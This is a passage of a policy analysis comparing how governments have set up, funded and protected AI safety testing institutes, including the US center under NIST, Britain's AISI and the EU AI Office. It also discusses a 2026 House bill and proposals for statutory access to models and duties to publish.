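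Both readings could turn out to be right, because a center useful to the White House may gain influence inside the government but lose the freedom to publish.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. The center's staff may now have to satisfy Clayton and two White House offices as well as Raman and Lutnick.

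### Like the CDEI, but in demand

The center's history partly resembles the CDEI's decline. Both bodies got a new job and a name that put less emphasis on ethics or safety, though in Britain the new job came first. The CDEI lost its independent board a few months before its name changed, while the American center lost its permanent director a year after its first name change. In both cases outsiders found it harder to learn what the staff were doing.

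The comparison is loose, because the center never had an independent board or a separate duty to report to the legislature. The most important difference is the demand for the work. By 2023 few British ministers seem to have cared what the CDEI did, and nobody had fought over it. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American center test their models, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money, and a senator from the president's party wanted its reports back. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models.

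However, another agency could meet the demand for testing. The center's remit covers only unclassified evaluations, and the NSA has its own Super Intelligence Security Center. If the most sensitive tests go to the NSA, CAISSI could lose much of its purpose while keeping its name and its place in NIST. The administration can make that change without a vote unless Congress passes a bill to put the center into law.

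## What the earlier record implies for the institutes

Most AI safety institutes have no more legal protection than the CDEI had, because a government set each one up by its own decision and could close it the same way. An American bill would put the Commerce Department's center into law, and British ministers once promised something similar for AISI. A statute would make both harder to close quietly, but it would not have prevented most of the problems at either institute in 2026, which were mainly about access to models and permission to publish.

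### Institutes elsewhere

The table gives the terms on which governments set up five other institutes.

| Institute | Host | Legal basis | Money | Power to demand access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision, 2024; tasks in the AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget | Yes |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision, 2024 | Through its host | No |
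| Canada | Innovation ministry | Government decision, 2024 | C$50 million over five years | No |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government decision, 2024 | S$50 million for the research centre that became the institute | No |
| Australia | Industry department | Government decision, 2025 | A$29.9 million | No |

The EU AI Office is a regulator as well as a testing body. It can ask the maker of a general-purpose model for documents, such as the company's own test results. If these do not show whether the company is obeying the AI Act, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the source code if necessary. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only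 since August 2026. The rules mainly concern models that companies already offer in the EU, so they do not guarantee the access before release that AISI gets by agreement.

The Commission could close the office but would have to give its work to someone else, because the act requires the Commission to enforce the rules. None of the other four institutes has that protection. Japan's and Singapore's belong to older institutions with other work, and ethics councils with that arrangement tended to survive. Canada's money runs out around 2029 unless the government renews it. Australia's institute was due to open in early 2026 and to draw on expertise from other agencies, industry and foreign partners (Werner 2026, *Australia Scraps Planned AI Advisory Body After 15-Month Recruitment Process*).

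These institutes work together through a network that nine governments and the European Commission formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops "safety" but describes the work fairly well. Members run the same tests on the same models and compare results, because a small change in method can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. In a 2025 exercise, they tested whether AI agents would leak private information, help with fraud or carry out cyber-attacks. The network has no power over its members. Britain and the United States both belonged to it when the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI.

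### Testers are not quite advisers

Greasley and Hanretty found that British public bodies with tasks of their own were about half as likely to be abolished in a given year as advisory bodies. An institute is more like the first group, because it tests models and does not just give opinions. The comparison with the CDEI therefore probably overstates the risk that a government will close an institute outright.

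The earlier record may also understate the risk of losing technical staff. A council could carry on for years with part-time members and a borrowed secretariat, but an institute needs engineers whom AI companies would pay much more. It could keep its name, host and statute while losing most of the people able to test a new model.

The CDEI needed independence so that it could tell ministers their policy was wrong, whereas a testing institute needs it mostly to report its measurements accurately, even when they embarrass a company or a government that wants to promote the industry. Most of the legal remedies proposed for institutes are borrowed from advisory bodies, and some suit testing better than others.

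### The House bill

The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act 29–0 on 25 June 2026. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that members amended before the vote, would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST. This would be another new name for the existing center. Companies could choose whether to have their models tested, and the director would have no power to make or enforce rules.

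The bill would add the center to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which also created the National AI Advisory Committee. That committee still exists in law but may have no members. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run a safety institute but does not require one.

The bill gave the commerce secretary three months to appoint a first director, which dealt with part of this problem. It set no deadline for replacing a director who leaves and no limit on the reasons for dismissing one. Under the bill, Collin Burns could still have lost the job after four days, and the center could still have gone from July to November without a permanent head.

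The director would gain a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center would stay in NIST but have the access that some people hope to get by moving it closer to the president. But nothing in the text stops White House officials from giving the center's staff informal instructions.

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, said the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, planned to make the center's work permanent. But the June text would end the center's legal basis five years after enactment. An ordinary statute, with no end date, would stay in force if Congress did nothing. Under the June text, the center would close or again depend on a Commerce Secretary's decision.

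As of August, the bill tracker Modern Action still showed the committee vote as the latest action. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then must start again.

### Twenty million dollars, if Congress votes it

The bill authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, but the center gets the money only if Congress also includes it in each year's funding bill. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding at that second step in 1995.

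Twenty million dollars would be about twice the center's present budget. Obernolte still called it "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the June text's limit on specialist hiring, which lets the secretary bring in no more than 15 experts outside the normal rules on recruitment and pay. That limit could hurt the center as much as a small budget, because the center has to compete with AI companies for the same people.

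The Trump administration had asked for more than the bill authorises. In *NIST Budget Update* (2026), NIST officials Gates and Szakal put the 2027 request for the center at $28 million, up from $11 million. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from about $844 million to $729 million. The center relies on those laboratories for some of its expertise, so part of the increase might only replace help it now gets from them.

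The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its funding bills on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI among the fields the money should support, but gives no figure for the center. The House and Senate had not agreed on a final amount when the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the talks, and a temporary measure was funding agencies until 11 December.

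A fee on large AI developers would provide steadier funding than a yearly vote, much as drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration. James and colleagues found that British agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to close. But a testing body funded by fees has a reason to please the companies that pay them. Budgets approved for several years at a time would avoid this problem and let an institute offer engineers the prospect of more than a year's work.

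### A right to see the models

A legal power to obtain information would do more than any other remedy to fix AISI's main weakness. New York's task force was set up by statute but still could not obtain a list of the city's algorithms. An institute with a statute but no right of access could likewise fail to get information from AI companies.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a larger bill that approaches the problem indirectly. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing the risks of their models and hire a licensed outside auditor to check that they follow it. The center would certify the auditors, who would have a right to see company materials and would send it their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. FedScoop reports that the bill would also authorise $100 million a year for the center for 2027 to 2029.

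Using outside auditors would spare the center from hiring hundreds of inspectors. It would also give the auditors the access that reviewers of the British police software lacked when they received blacked-out documents. But each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, so a strict auditor might lose business to a lenient one. The center would still need enough staff to repeat some of the checks and withdraw certificates.

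The draft is also politically contentious because it would override many state AI laws. Safety groups have urged Congress not to replace strong state rules with weaker federal ones. A popular proposal to protect one small center therefore depends partly on the outcome of that much larger dispute.

Senators considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, then published her own principles for a law that would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*,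 2026).

### What Britain promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle said a bill would make their voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The bill has not appeared. According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), the measures of October 2026 covered finding weaknesses in government systems, responding to rogue agents and reporting incidents. They included neither a statute for AISI nor compulsory access to models.

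The delay resembles that of the CDEI's statute, which ministers also called important and then postponed until they no longer wanted it. A law to protect AISI could be short, though. The National Data Guardian's act could serve as a model, and a backbench MP could introduce a similar bill, as Peter Bone did for the Guardian.

Compulsory access would be harder. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company under pressure from the White House might launch there later. Such a law would have put Anthropic and OpenAI in a difficult position in September 2026 without necessarily getting AISI the models. It would be more useful against a company that refused access for its own reasons.

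Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. AISI could set the standards that outside firms must meet before they test AI for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that qualify. Government contracts would then give companies a reason to cooperate. The scheme would also give AISI's work a regular user, and having one helped the EU's expert group and the NSCAI more than any formal power did.

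### Publishing, replying and stopping

Under the House bill, the director "may" publish evaluations. This would at least let the director decide, but a director whom the secretary can dismiss would probably have obeyed the June 2026 instruction to stop. Information from a company would also stay secret unless the company agreed to release it.

A limited duty to publish could require an institute to list each model within a fixed time of testing it, give a short public finding on it, and send the remaining results to a legislative committee in private. Requiring institutes to publish every result would be unwise, since some results could help an attacker. Britain's register of algorithms suggests that someone would have to enforce even the limited duty, since departments published little until officials chased them.

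Requiring the government to reply would probably achieve less. British ministers missed their own six-month deadline for responding to the CDEI's reviews, and a binding deadline might only have produced timely replies with less substance. Test results are also often urgent. If an institute finds that a model can help beginners make a biological weapon, requiring a named official to decide what to do within days matters more than requiring a minister to write back. For less urgent questions, such as whether the law has a gap, a reply to a parliamentary committee would still be useful.

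A fixed term with a defined task worked well for the EU's expert group because its report was finished when officials needed it. Testing has no natural end, since companies keep releasing models, but an institute could still set deadlines for single jobs, such as writing a testing standard. A compulsory review after five years would give legislators most of the benefit of the House bill's end date without closing the center if they were too busy to renew it.

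### The case for leaving the law alone

One serious argument against legislating at all is that the law may not keep up with AI. AISI has changed its name, priorities and department in three years without waiting for Parliament. An act written in 2023 might have concentrated on chatbots, before autonomous agents began breaking into other organisations' systems. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, for example, had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the EU has since had to postpone the act's rules for high-risk systems.

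This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but a weaker objection to a short act that protects the office without prescribing its methods. The House bill sensibly lets the director define which AI systems the center covers and update the definition later.

The other objection is that companies may share less with a body that can punish them. They now give institutes early access partly because they get free expert testing and keep control of what they hand over. The House bill addresses this objection by barring governments from using the shared information to regulate the company that supplied it. That might encourage companies to share more, but it could also leave officials aware of a danger and unable to act on the evidence.

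Europe's experience is some evidence that binding rules don't end cooperation. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with its rules on general-purpose models, although Meta refused. But the companies that signed had a large market to protect, and signing a code is easier than handing over an unreleased model. A smaller country that wants compulsory access would be in a stronger position if it made the demand together with other countries.
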